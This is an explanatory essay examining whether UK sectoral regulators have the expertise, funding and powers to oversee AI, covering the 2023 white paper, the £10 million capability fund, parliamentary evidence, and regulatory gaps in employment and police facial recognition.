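# Do UK sectoral regulators have the expertise and resources to oversee AI?

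## What has the UK asked its existing regulators to do about AI, and why?

The United Kingdom has no dedicated regulator for artificial intelligence. Since 2023 it has relied mainly on the existing regulators of particular industries or areas of law to deal with AI in their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator handles diagnostic software and the financial regulator handles automated lending. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out this approach in a white paper (a formal statement of policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), and the Labour government elected in July 2024 has largely kept it. A separate government body, the AI Security Institute, tests the most advanced models, but it is not a regulator. Much therefore depends on whether the existing regulators have the skilled staff, money, legal powers and working links with one another that they need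 to oversee AI.

Six of them come up most often:

- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law across the economy.
- Ofcom regulates communications, including broadcasting, telecoms and online safety.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets.
- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law.
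- The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) is the equality regulator for Great Britain.
- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices, including software that counts as a device.

People usually call these "sectoral" regulators, although the ICO, the CMA and the EHRC work across every sector.

Counts of the regulators involved vary widely. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its February 2024 response to consultation on the white paper, lists 13 regulators whose work AI affects. They are the six above, the Bank of England, and the regulators of schools, exams, legal services, nuclear safety, workplace safety and energy. Ministers also approached the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department, and including it brings the total to 14. Katherine Holden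 of techUK, a trade association of around 1,000 technology companies, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry that she thought the UK had more than 95 regulators in all. That total includes bodies for which AI may be a marginal concern.

### The white paper of March 2023

The central idea predates the white paper. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, traces it from 2020 to a July 2022 policy paper, in which ministers held that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". They reasoned that the same technology can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Even within critical infrastructure, software that spots superficial scratches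 on machinery poses little risk. The government therefore declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies.

The UK government gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI. Under safety, security and robustness, AI systems should work reliably and their operators should keep assessing the risks. Under appropriate transparency and explainability, people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, as far as is appropriate in the setting, how the system reaches its results. Under fairness, AI systems should not discriminate unlawfully, breach other legal rights or create unfair market outcomes. Under accountability and governance, there should be clear lines of responsibility from developer to user. Under contestability and redress, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

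The UK government asked each regulator to apply the principles to the uses of AI within its remit, publish guidance on how the principles fit with existing law, and write joint guidance with other regulators where more than one oversees the same business. The government did not plan to widen any regulator's remit, and it created no new rights or routes to redress for the public.

The principles also had no legal force. Ministers expected to add a statutory duty later, requiring regulators to have "due regard" to them, but said they would drop the idea if monitoring showed no need for it. The duty would have been light, since a regulator could consider a principle and conclude that its sector required no action. But some regulators had told the government that they lacked a statutory basis even for considering the principles. A committee chair later asked Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible,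 how a one-clause bill creating the duty could stifle innovation. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she answered that regulators have to follow legislation anyway and that the white paper aimed to make them more consistent with one another. Her answer did not resolve the difficulty, because each regulator has to follow its own statutes, and those may not mention explainability or redress.

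The government planned to coordinate the regulators through a central support function of its own. Its staff would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new ones, and look for risks that no regulator covered. They would also help regulators interpret the principles consistently, identify regulators whose remit, powers or capabilities fell short, advise innovators and the public, track AI rules in other countries, and monitor whether the scheme worked. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the ICO, Ofcom, the CMA and the FCA already coordinated, had not been set up to do all of this. Ministers left open whether an independent body should eventually take over the work.

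In its AI white paper, the government rejected a new AI regulator because it would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of existing expert regulators. It also argued that early legislation risked burdening businesses before anyone understood the technology well enough. The case against a new regulator relied on the expertise of existing ones, but the government also reported that its own research had found potential capability gaps at "many, but not all, regulators", both in technical knowledge of AI and in the capacity to absorb and share that knowledge.

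### What the February 2024 response changed

The consultation received 409 written responses. Most respondents to the question about a statutory duty thought it would clarify regulators' mandates, though nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources to carry it out. Around a third wanted further legal measures, and many suggested wider powers for regulators. Nearly all who commented on the central functions supported them.

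The UK government kept the five principles non-statutory and left the existing regulators in charge. It added a £10 million fund for regulators' AI skills and tools, a steering committee of officials and regulators, initial guidance on applying the principles, and a review of gaps in regulators' powers and remits. A new team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had begun to monitor risks across sectors. The department and its AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) had grown from around 20 people working on AI in February 2023 to over 160 by the end of the year, but these people worked for central government, not for the regulators.

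Ministers also argued for future binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. This partly departed from regulating AI at the point of use, because the obligations would apply to developers however their models were used.

For the time being, ministers asked each listed regulator to publish a strategic update by 30 April 2024. The update was to cover the steps the regulator was taking in response to the white paper, the AI risks in its field, its current capability compared with what it needed, and its plans for the next 12 months. Regulators could decide the form and content of their updates, so ministers had no common measure for comparing their readiness.

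### The case for the model, and its condition

Much of the harm that AI can do is already unlawful. A lender that discriminates by race breaks the Equality Act whether a clerk or an algorithm made the decision. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that a language model that writes poetry carries different risks from one that recommends medical treatment. A regulator that knows hospitals is better placed to judge the medical risks. It can also weigh the risk of using a tool against the harm of going without it, which regulators had asked the government to take into account. And it already has inspectors, legal powers and dealings with the firms concerned, whereas a new body would have to acquire all three and then agree with every existing regulator on who is responsible for what.

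Ostmann pointed out that the ICO and the CMA already work across sectors, so the choice was between existing bodies and a new one, rather than between sectoral and cross-sectoral regulation, as it is usually described.

Industry largely agreed. Holden told the same committee that techUK found the approach proportionate, risk-based and focused on outcomes, and that regulators understood both their own rules and how firms in their field were using AI. Donelan wrote in the foreword to the 2024 response that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the UK's approach. This is a minister's summary, and the companies had an interest in the approach because regulating the uses of AI places most duties on the businesses that deploy it and relatively few on those that build the models. Their support is good evidence that developers found the approach workable, but weaker evidence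 that it protects the public.

Holden's support depended on regulators having the "capacity and capability" for their new role, which would require additional funding. She named the FCA, the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom as particularly advanced, but said that some of the others lacked the capacity or had not yet thought about what AI meant for them. She thought all regulators needed a baseline of expertise, though not all to the same depth. She wanted the central function to set one definition of high-risk AI for every regulator. techUK's members wanted that function to be meaningfully independent of ministers and to report almost directly to Parliament.

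Supporters and critics of using existing regulators to oversee AI disagreed less about the design than about whether it would be funded. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, accepted that regulating close to the point of use had many advantages. But he objected that it works only if regulators are well resourced, have adequate powers, coordinate, and together cover every area that AI affects. His institute's research strongly indicated that the UK did not yet meet those conditions. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* likewise called for significantly more funding, AI expertise and powers for existing regulators.

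### What readiness would require

The government commissioned research on this before it wrote the white paper. The Alan Turing Institute's public policy programme produced *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022) for the Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit. The researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and remits, and consulted a working group of regulators that the ICO convened. They also piloted a survey to track the readiness of every UK regulator. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, no single list of regulators existed, so the researchers had to compile their own. It ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which regulates horseshoeing.

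The study distinguished the regulation of AI, meaning oversight of the AI that firms use, from AI for regulation, meaning a regulator's own use of AI, for instance to detect breaches of consumer law online. The researchers thought the two belonged together because a regulator that uses AI learns how to question others about it.

Researchers found significant gaps in readiness at three levels. System-level readiness concerns the regulatory landscape as a whole, including whether regulators share knowledge and a common vocabulary. Organisational readiness is a single regulator's ability to take in new knowledge about AI, spread it among its staff and change its practices. Participant readiness concerns individuals, from case officers to chief executives. Interviewees described limited skills, tight resources, weak coordination, and difficulty attracting and keeping specialists. Gilbert + Tobin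 reported that organisational shortcomings were the most prominent and that regulators largely attributed them to a lack of strong senior leadership, a problem that hiring a few data scientists would not solve.

The evidence comes mostly from regulators' descriptions of themselves, and it predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But regulators had little to gain from exaggerating how weak their leadership was, and general-purpose chatbots have since made AI harder to oversee.

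As a remedy, the Alan Turing Institute proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub. Regulators of any size could choose to use it for training, technical staff, shared tools, risk mapping and gap analysis. A small regulator with only two or three cases a year that needed machine-learning expertise would not have to recruit its own team. The hub would sit in a politically independent centre of AI expertise. The Institute itself fits that description well, but the preference for independence also came from the interviews. According to Gilbert + Tobin, regulators unanimously opposed a single AI regulator and also opposed a coordinating unit inside government, which they saw as a threat to their independence. The white paper agreed with them about the single regulator but, at least initially, put coordination inside government. It treated a common pool of experts only as an option for consultation.

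### One hiring tool, three regulators

The white paper illustrates these demands with a fictional recruitment company that uses AI to shortlist candidates from their application forms. The UK government said the EHRC, the ICO and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, which policed recruitment agencies, should work on joint guidance for such a firm.

Suppose the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men who apply and 18 of every 100 women. The EHRC would need to know whether relevant qualifications explain the difference, or whether the tool has learned to mark applicants down for something more common among women, such as a career break. Under the Equality Act, a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. To test that justification, the EHRC's staff would have to understand the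 training data and judge whether a less discriminatory version of the tool would have worked as well.

The ICO would instead ask what personal data the same system uses, what the company tells applicants, and whether a recruiter reviews the ranking or merely approves it. The last question matters because data protection law requires extra safeguards for decisions made by a machine alone. The inspectorate would need to know which agencies use such tools, and whether an agency that bought one can explain its results and take responsibility for them.

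These inquiries can also conflict. The company cannot easily check its shortlists for racial bias without data on applicants' race, which is among the most sensitive data it could hold. The white paper acknowledged that such conflicts arise and left regulators to resolve them using their judgement. If the EHRC urged firms to collect the data while the ICO urged them to hold as little as possible, a small recruiter would risk going against one of them whatever it did. Joint guidance could resolve this, but only if each regulator had staff who understood both bias testing and its own branch of law.

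The bias may have started even earlier, in a general-purpose model that the tool's supplier bought and adapted. Birtwistle told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that very few regulators have the scope and powers to look that far up the supply chain. The ICO can investigate how a developer used personal data to build a model, but an inspectorate of recruitment agencies has no obvious way to examine the model's development.

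## Do the regulators have enough skilled staff and money?

In 2023, ministers could not tell Parliament how many people at the regulators worked on AI, or how much of their budgets went on it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which sponsors the ICO and Ofcom, said in a written answer on the website Parallel Parliament that these bodies did their AI work as part of wider activity and that it was hard to separate out. Separating it is difficult because a data scientist who examines a lending algorithm may spend the rest of the year on ordinary statistics. Parliament therefore relies on what each regulator's senior staff say under questioning, and they do not all count the same people.

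### The regulators' own accounts

In October 2023 four regulators told MPs that they could cope. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the chair asked whether Ofcom was equipped to regulate AI, and its chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, replied, "The short answer is yes". Ofcom had about 50 people in data science and machine learning, out of a staff of around 1,350. It had started about five years earlier with a team of 15 or so working on language models. Dawes thought 50 was enough for the time being. But outside online safety, the Treasury had held Ofcom's budget flat in cash terms for many years, and she said Ofcom would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI.

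Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said its data, technology and innovation division had about 500 people, 75 of them in advanced analytics. The larger figure covers a whole division, so it is not directly comparable with Ofcom's smaller one. The FCA does not audit firms' models itself. If it needs a closer look, it asks for a report from an outside expert. Otherwise, it relies on firms' own assurances and on holding their managers responsible for what their systems do.

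Will Hayter of the CMA gave no headcount, but said the CMA was "doing okay so far" in recruiting data scientists and engineers, though there was always a risk that they would leave for bigger salaries. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, was confident about the ICO's powers and preparation, but said the ICO cannot control some of the demands on it and has to move staff from one problem to another. The four regulators shared a central DRCF unit of about 18 people.

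Dawes had an obvious chance to ask for more money and did not, which makes her assessment more credible. But techUK had called these same four regulators particularly advanced, so their confidence is weak evidence about other regulators. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, an advisory body, reported in March 2024 that some regulators had told it tight finances limited how quickly and widely they could deal with AI.

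The department collected the regulators' strategic updates on 1 May 2024. The FCA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) update* welcomed the government's approach and focused on how firms could adopt AI safely and how AI was affecting consumers and markets. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has less of a digital background, gave a more practical account of its needs when it applied for government money a year later. According to its *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), it had already piloted a regulatory sandbox (where firms and regulators try out a technology under supervision), commissioned research on machine learning, and written shared principles with its American and Canadian counterparts. It still proposed to hire a contractor with "cutting-edge technical knowledge" of AI to run a workshop, advise at technical meetings and help write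 the final report. Its own staff would supply specialists in two or three technical disciplines. This is a sensible division of labour for a regulator that sees few AI cases, provided that its inspectors learn enough to question the contractor's advice.

By February 2026 Ofcom had around 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI and machine learning. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, gave these figures in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). If Breeze and Dawes were counting the same kind of staff, Ofcom had added about ten in a little over two years. Over the same period it took on the Online Safety Act, which covers an estimated 150,000 services. Breeze called the pace of change the biggest challenge but said Ofcom had the resources to meet it. Three weeks later Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the same committee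 that Ofcom's hiring of machine learning engineers had "very significantly increased". Ofcom's two figures suggest a smaller increase, although the mix of skills within the total may have changed.

The EHRC was much worse off. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the same inquiry that its budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, which was then the minimum it needed to carry out its statutory functions. She described this as a 35% cut over ten years, presumably after inflation, and expected only a small cost-of-living increase in the coming financial year. Since 2012 the EHRC had also taken on more duties, including gender pay gap reporting.

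Stephenson said the EHRC lacked capacity more than powers to tackle biased AI. It can already demand evidence and examine the data behind a system that appears to discriminate. It had recently supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the app's facial recognition did not recognise him. He could not have afforded the case alone. Such cases are expensive and complicated, so how many the EHRC can take on depends on its budget.

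Stephenson said that ministers had promised, in the response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), to talk to regulators about their future capacity before the next spending review, but that no such conversation took place with the EHRC. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark had told Parliament that departments were "working proactively with regulators" and supporting their AI capability needs (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). These statements can both be true if departments talked to some regulators but not to the EHRC, which is one of the regulators with the least money.

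### What became of the £10 million

The government announced its £10 million for regulators on 6 February 2024, alongside £90 million for nine AI research hubs. Ministers said regulators would use the money for research and development, and that officials would work with them over the following weeks and months to decide how best to use it (PublicTechnology, *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise*, 2024). In *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities*, Tarran (2024) asked whether the money would satisfy critics who thought the government had been "too slow" to equip regulators.

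The £10 million was slow to reach the regulators. Before the July 2024 election, an MP or peer asked how much of it the department had allocated, and the department gave no figure. According to Parallel Parliament, the department was still designing the funding mechanism, expected to launch the fund that summer, and planned to allocate the money during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 financial years.

On 3 September 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced £2.7 million for regulators' AI capability. The Regulatory Innovation Office, a unit in his department that works to streamline regulation, chose the projects by competition through an AI Capability Fund. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* does not specify whether the £2.7 million was new money or part of the £10 million. The timing suggests it was part of the £10 million, which ministers had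 planned to spend over two years ending in 2025–26. If so, the awards used just over a quarter of that sum, and the announcement does not account for the other £7.3 million.

The known awards went to varied projects:

- The DRCF received £800,000 from the fund for an online library where firms can look up what its four members require of them, as DRCF (2025) announced.
- The nuclear regulator won £261,028 for a project running from September 2025 to March 2026, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR awarded quarter of a million pounds to develop AI capability* (2025).
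- Ofgem, the energy regulator, received support for an AI tool to speed up approvals of clean energy infrastructure.
- The Civil Aviation Authority planned to use AI to analyse air accident reports and to speed up the adoption of drones.

*AI project funding for raft of UK regulators aims to lower hurdles* (Hersey, 2025) also lists the privacy regulator among those the money would help. Eligibility extended beyond the 14 regulators that ministers had asked for strategic updates, since it included the aviation regulator.

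Much of this money pays for regulators to use AI or helps firms understand the rules. The Alan Turing Institute argued in 2022 that regulators learn about AI by using it, so these projects may indirectly help oversight. But a tool that speeds up Ofgem's planning approvals does not equip Ofgem to assess an energy supplier's pricing algorithm.

The nuclear project came closer to overseeing AI. Its two test cases were software that interprets X-ray images of welds and software that separates intermediate-level from low-level radioactive waste. The regulator, the Environment Agency and nuclear companies would work through a mock safety case for each. They would consider how the AI might fail and with what consequences, what independent safeguards would remain, and how to divide responsibility between the software and its human operator. Even so, the project's first stated aim was to speed up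 the use of AI. The bid also warned of the "compressed timescale". A seven-month grant can pay for a contractor and some workshops, but a regulator cannot easily use it to create a permanent post, because it must fund the salary itself once the grant ends.

The Regulatory Innovation Office has other funds that are easy to confuse with this one. In October 2025 the government promised £8.9 million through the Office for 16 projects, including an ICO panel on neurotechnology and a tool that scans streamed videos for film classification, according to MLex's *UK privacy, film regulators among recipients of £9m innovation funding* (2025). The money was meant to reduce the regulatory burden on technology businesses, so counting it as spending on AI oversight would overstate the total. In January 2026 the technology secretary wrote to 19 regulators asking them to publish further plans, on enabling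 safe innovation with AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Was £10 million "clearly insufficient"?

Before any of these awards, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million fund "clearly insufficient" in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May. MPs found that the success of the UK's approach depended on the regulators' powers, coordination and resources, but thought the challenge could be summed up in the word "capacity". They wanted the next government to publish its review of gaps in the regulators' powers quickly and to legislate where necessary. They also wanted the new steering committee to be able to direct regulators whose remits overlapped, while respecting their independence, and proposed joint investigations, simpler referrals and more sharing of information.

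The committee divided the £10 million equally among the 14 regulators and found that each would get about £714,000. That is 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover by the committee's calculation, which implies a turnover of about £8.4 billion. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, warned that regulators were "under-resourced" compared with developers, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024).

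Microsoft's turnover is a poor measure of what regulators need, although the arithmetic is right. It includes everything the company sells in the UK, and regulators deal mostly with the organisations that use AI. A developer's wealth matters when the company fights an investigation or competes with regulators for staff. Otherwise, the cost of regulation depends on how much work there is and what it costs to hire people who can do it.

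Hayter had told MPs that the CMA's budget would have to grow tenfold to match technology companies' pay. Dawes thought regulators did not have to match it. Ofcom recruited people from universities and research institutes who cared about public policy, and often needed to offer only a little more money. She thought this was much harder under civil service pay scales, which the CMA has to work within and which a research grant does not change.

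If a specialist costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £714,000 would pay for seven specialists for one year, and the whole £10 million would pay for a team of 60, the size of Ofcom's, for about 20 months. Seven specialists would make a large difference to a small regulator that had none, but they would leave when the money ran out.

The sum looks even smaller next to regulators' existing budgets. An equal share would have been a one-off payment worth about 4% of the EHRC's annual budget. If Stephenson's 35% does refer to purchasing power, restoring what the EHRC has lost would take about £9 million a year. That is nearly as much as the whole fund, and it would not pay for any additional work on AI.

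The work also has to be repeated. According to *Letter from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods to Chancellor*, when the Bank of England and the FCA consulted on AI in 2022, some respondents suggested "live guidance" because the technology was changing so quickly. Regulators would need staff to keep revising such guidance. The government planned on a larger scale for its own use of AI. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, estimated that a single team developing AI tools for departments would need £101 million over five years. That is about £20 million a year, or twice the regulators' entire fund. The committee's comparison with Microsoft was weak, but these better measures all support its conclusion.

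The committee recommended that the next government agree further funding with regulators and consider a one-off or recurring levy on industry to supplement or replace public money for AI work. The FCA already funds all its work with fees from the firms it regulates, and the ICO combines fees with a government grant. A levy would help most at bodies like the EHRC that depend on public money. But Ofcom also charges fees, and Dawes still complained of a tight budget, because the government caps what Ofcom can spend. A levy would therefore add capacity only if the Treasury let regulators spend the proceeds. The committee also did not say who should pay. Charging only developers would exempt the many businesses that use AI, although those businesses create most of the regulators' work.

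### The reply from ministers, and the Lords

Labour was in office by the time the government replied, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025) of 10 January, and it agreed with the aim. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the government's commitment to ensure that regulators have "the right expertise and resources" to make proportionate decisions about AI. The government would fund their AI capabilities and keep working with the Regulatory Innovation Office. The office would help regulators update their rules, speed up approvals and work together, according to another law firm's summary, Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. Neither summary mentions a new sum of money or an answer on the levy. The £2.7 million followed eight months later.

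Two House of Lords committees had raised related concerns. The Industry and Regulators Committee's report of February 2024, *Who watches the watchdogs?*, covers the performance, independence and accountability of regulators in general, rather than AI. But the Commons committee quoted its finding that some regulators seemed to lack the resources for their existing functions, and that others had taken on new responsibilities without a matching increase in resources. AI is a further responsibility, and some regulators already have a shortfall.

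The government was more confident in its reply to the Communications and Digital Committee's report on large language models. In *Government Response*, Donelan (2024) wrote that it had "already empowered our existing expert regulators" to deal with AI risks. She wrote this in April 2024, before the £10 million fund had opened. Her claim is defensible for the legal powers of a regulator such as the ICO, but it does not hold for the staff and money regulators need to use such powers.

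### Can the AI Security Institute fill the gap?

Ministers also point to the AI Security Institute. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it complements the regulators because it understands AI models more deeply before their release, and that it often speaks to Ofcom. He described its access to unreleased models as unparalleled. The Institute has also shown that a public body can recruit AI specialists. By 2024 it had hired from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and leading universities.

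This help is valuable where the risk lies in the underlying model. If a new chatbot readily gives instructions for self-harm, the Institute's testers are well placed to discover it and warn Ofcom. But many problems that reach regulators arise in narrower systems, or in how organisations use them. Stephenson cited a Home Office report that found the facial recognition algorithm used with the police national database produced false matches in up to 9.9% of cases for black women. She added that London police had used live facial recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. Testing the latest chatbots would not have revealed either problem. The Institute's priorities have also moved further from such cases. Narayan said it changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" because its work increasingly concerned national security.

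The Institute also cannot act for a regulator. It says it does not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted. A regulator that receives a warning from it still needs staff who can interpret the findings, investigate the company using the model and defend a decision in court. In its January 2025 reply to the committee, the government promised to put the Institute on a statutory footing. In February 2026, Narayan said he had seen no reason to change its institutional design. Without legislation, regulators have no statutory right to its specialists' time.

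## Which uses of AI fall between regulators, and can cooperation close the gaps?

A regulator can act only where Parliament has given it authority. If no public body is responsible for how employers use AI to manage staff, hiring more data scientists at existing regulators will not help a worker whom an algorithm has marked for dismissal. In February 2024, ministers promised to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits.

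That review appears never to have come out, although the Commons science committee asked for it in May 2024. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that officials, regulators and the Alan Turing Institute had done considerable work on what changes regulators needed to their scope and powers, but that ministers had announced no plans to address the gaps (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to another committee in September 2026 that the government was "continuing to examine carefully" how existing institutions and rules needed to respond. More than two and a half years after the promise, the best public accounts of the gaps come from outside government or from the regulators.

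### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Institute published *Regulating AI in the UK* in July 2023, four months after the white paper. It judged the government's plans on whether they covered the uses of AI that matter, whether regulators could carry them out, and whether they would take effect soon enough. To assess coverage, its researchers looked at which parts of the economy had a regulator that could apply the five principles. They also commissioned AWO, a data rights agency, to work out what protection the law would give people in hypothetical cases, such as the use of AI to manage staff or advise benefit claimants.

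The report found that large parts of the economy had no regulator of their own, or only partial coverage. Recruitment and employment had no dedicated regulator, and an uneven set of bodies oversaw schools and policing. There was mostly no outside regulator for government departments' work administering benefits or looking for tax fraud, or for private sectors such as retail. The report made 18 recommendations, including a statutory duty on regulators to apply the principles, wider powers, more money, and an ombudsman to help people harmed by AI.

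Birtwistle's list in October 2025 was much the same. He named employment, recruitment, benefits and tax administration as areas without a regulator, and added that education regulators have no explicit remit over the technology schools use. His two main requests were now to fund and empower the existing regulators, and to make the companies that build AI manage its risks through standards, requirements that apply before a product goes on sale, and powers to take unsafe products off the market. He thought very few rules applied to developing or selling AI outside safety fields such as medicine.

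In February 2026, however, the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked what might fall through the gaps, and Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that nothing "immediately springs to mind" that is outside the remits of all three regulators present. He pointed out that the other two, the ICO and the EHRC, work across the whole economy.

Breeze and Birtwistle were describing different kinds of coverage. The FCA authorises a bank, collects information from it and can question its managers at any time. No regulator does this for employers in general. The ICO or the EHRC can investigate an employer, but each covers only its own branch of law and has to choose a few cases from the entire economy. If scheduling software gives shop staff their shifts at a few hours' notice, but handles their data lawfully and does not discriminate, neither body has grounds to act.

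Where nobody supervises an activity, people have to enforce their own rights. Birtwistle told the committee that AWO had found the mechanisms for this would fail most people in most cases, because claims are expensive and unlikely to succeed. AWO based this finding on legal analysis, not on following real claimants, so it does not show how often people go without a remedy. But the costs and the difficulty of proof are real, and they are worst where a person does not know that an organisation used AI.

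### Hiring, monitoring and dismissal

Several bodies each cover some part of AI in the workplace. For example, a warehouse might score its staff on speed and send the lowest scorers to a disciplinary hearing. The ICO can ask whether the monitoring is proportionate and whether staff know about it. The EHRC can ask whether the scoring penalises disabled workers. The Health and Safety Executive can step in if the pace is injuring people. The Fair Work Agency, created under the Employment Rights Act 2025, enforces the minimum wage and the rules for employment agencies, among other things. A worker who is dismissed can claim unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal if they have worked there long enough.

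None of these bodies is responsible for checking, before the warehouse uses the score, whether the score measures performance well enough to justify disciplining anyone. The warehouse is hypothetical, but in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights said it had heard about AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action "without reasonable cause". The hiring tool described earlier raises the same problem.

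The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, argues that employment law has not kept up with AI, mainly because it relies on workers to challenge decisions whose reasoning they cannot see. A rejected applicant may never learn that software screened them out. If they do, the evidence they need for a discrimination claim belongs to the employer, or to a supplier that treats it as a trade secret.

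In April 2024 the TUC published its own draft law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. It concentrates on "high-risk" decisions, such as those on hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal. Employers would have to:

- assess the risks of an AI system and consult workers or their unions before using it for such decisions
- keep a register of the systems they use
- give a worker or applicant a personal explanation of a decision, and have a human reconsider it on request.

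The bill would also make discrimination claims easier to bring by shifting more of the burden of proof to the employer. It would protect employees from dismissal through unfair reliance on AI, ban emotion recognition used to workers' detriment, and give unions a right to data about their members. The bill has not become law, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 did not adopt its main provisions on AI.

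Those who think the bill is unnecessary reply that equality and data protection law already apply, and they have a good case on the wording of the law. Employers may not discriminate, whether through software or through managers, and the EHRC and the ICO both told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they had strong powers. William Malcolm of the ICO said it had enough powers to intervene when things go wrong, and would soon be able to require technical reports at the provider's expense. The Uber Eats driver did use equality law, but only with the EHRC's support.

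Since the TUC drafted its bill, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has changed data protection law to allow organisations to make fully automated decisions in more circumstances. Birtwistle expected this to make redress a bigger problem. Malcolm stressed that organisations must still provide safeguards, and said the ICO had to produce a code of practice on automated decisions. A good code could secure much of what the TUC wants on explanations and human review, but only Parliament can move the burden of proof or oblige employers to consult unions.

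The bill would give workers and unions rights that they would enforce mainly at tribunals. It would not create an inspectorate for AI at work, so it would not fill the gap as the Ada Lovelace Institute describes it, either. It would suit unionised workplaces best. In a small firm without a union, somebody would still have to notice the problem and bring a claim.

### Police use of live facial recognition

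Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with those on a police watchlist. The problem here is that oversight is split among many bodies. The ICO and the EHRC both have a role. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner promotes a code of practice on surveillance cameras, but cannot punish a force that ignores it. The College of Policing writes national guidance, an inspectorate examines how well forces perform, and another body investigates serious complaints. None of them has to approve a deployment, so the police decide for themselves when and where to use the cameras.

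The courts have supplied much of the detail on how police may use facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whom the force's cameras had probably scanned. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required. A force must therefore have clear policies on all three points before it uses the cameras.

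The judgment did not ban the technology, but it left some questions open for chief constables, such as how serious an offence must be to justify scanning thousands of passers-by. Birtwistle said police forces had complained that unclear law stopped them from using the technology where it would help. London's Metropolitan Police was keen to use it, but he said many other forces were more nervous in private and felt they were being asked to make decisions that should be made nationally. Gaps in regulation therefore do not always favour whoever is using the AI. Because some forces hold back while others press ahead, a person's chance of being scanned depends partly on where they live.

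In December 2025, the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies, including a single body to oversee police use of them. Shortly before the consultation closed, EHRC chair Mary-Ann Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that police had first used live facial recognition in 2016 and that the government was "only now" looking at regulating it. The proposals appear not to have become law by September 2026, when the committee called the overall legal landscape for AI "patchy and confused" and listed face scanning in public places among the uses that concerned it.

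Similar technology is spreading beyond the police. Birtwistle told the committee that Network Rail and Transport for London had run pilots of systems that try to infer people's emotions, attention or truthfulness from their bodies. When Alex Sobel MP asked the ICO both about AI agents and about who regulates emotion recognition, Malcolm answered only the question about agents. The ICO has a say wherever such a system processes personal data, but no regulator is clearly responsible for the wider question of whether anyone should sell a product marketed as detecting lies from a face.

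### Gaps the regulators have named

Breeze then qualified his reassurance, saying that the rapid spread of AI produced cases at the "fuzzy, grey edge" of Ofcom's remit or outside it, such as chatbots and image generators. The Online Safety Act covers three kinds of service: those where users encounter one another's content, search services, and providers of pornography. A social network with a built-in chatbot falls under the Act at least in part, and Ofcom was already investigating X over its chatbot Grok. An app where a teenager talks only to a chatbot may fit none of the three categories, even if the conversation is more harmful than anything on the network. Later that month the government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content.

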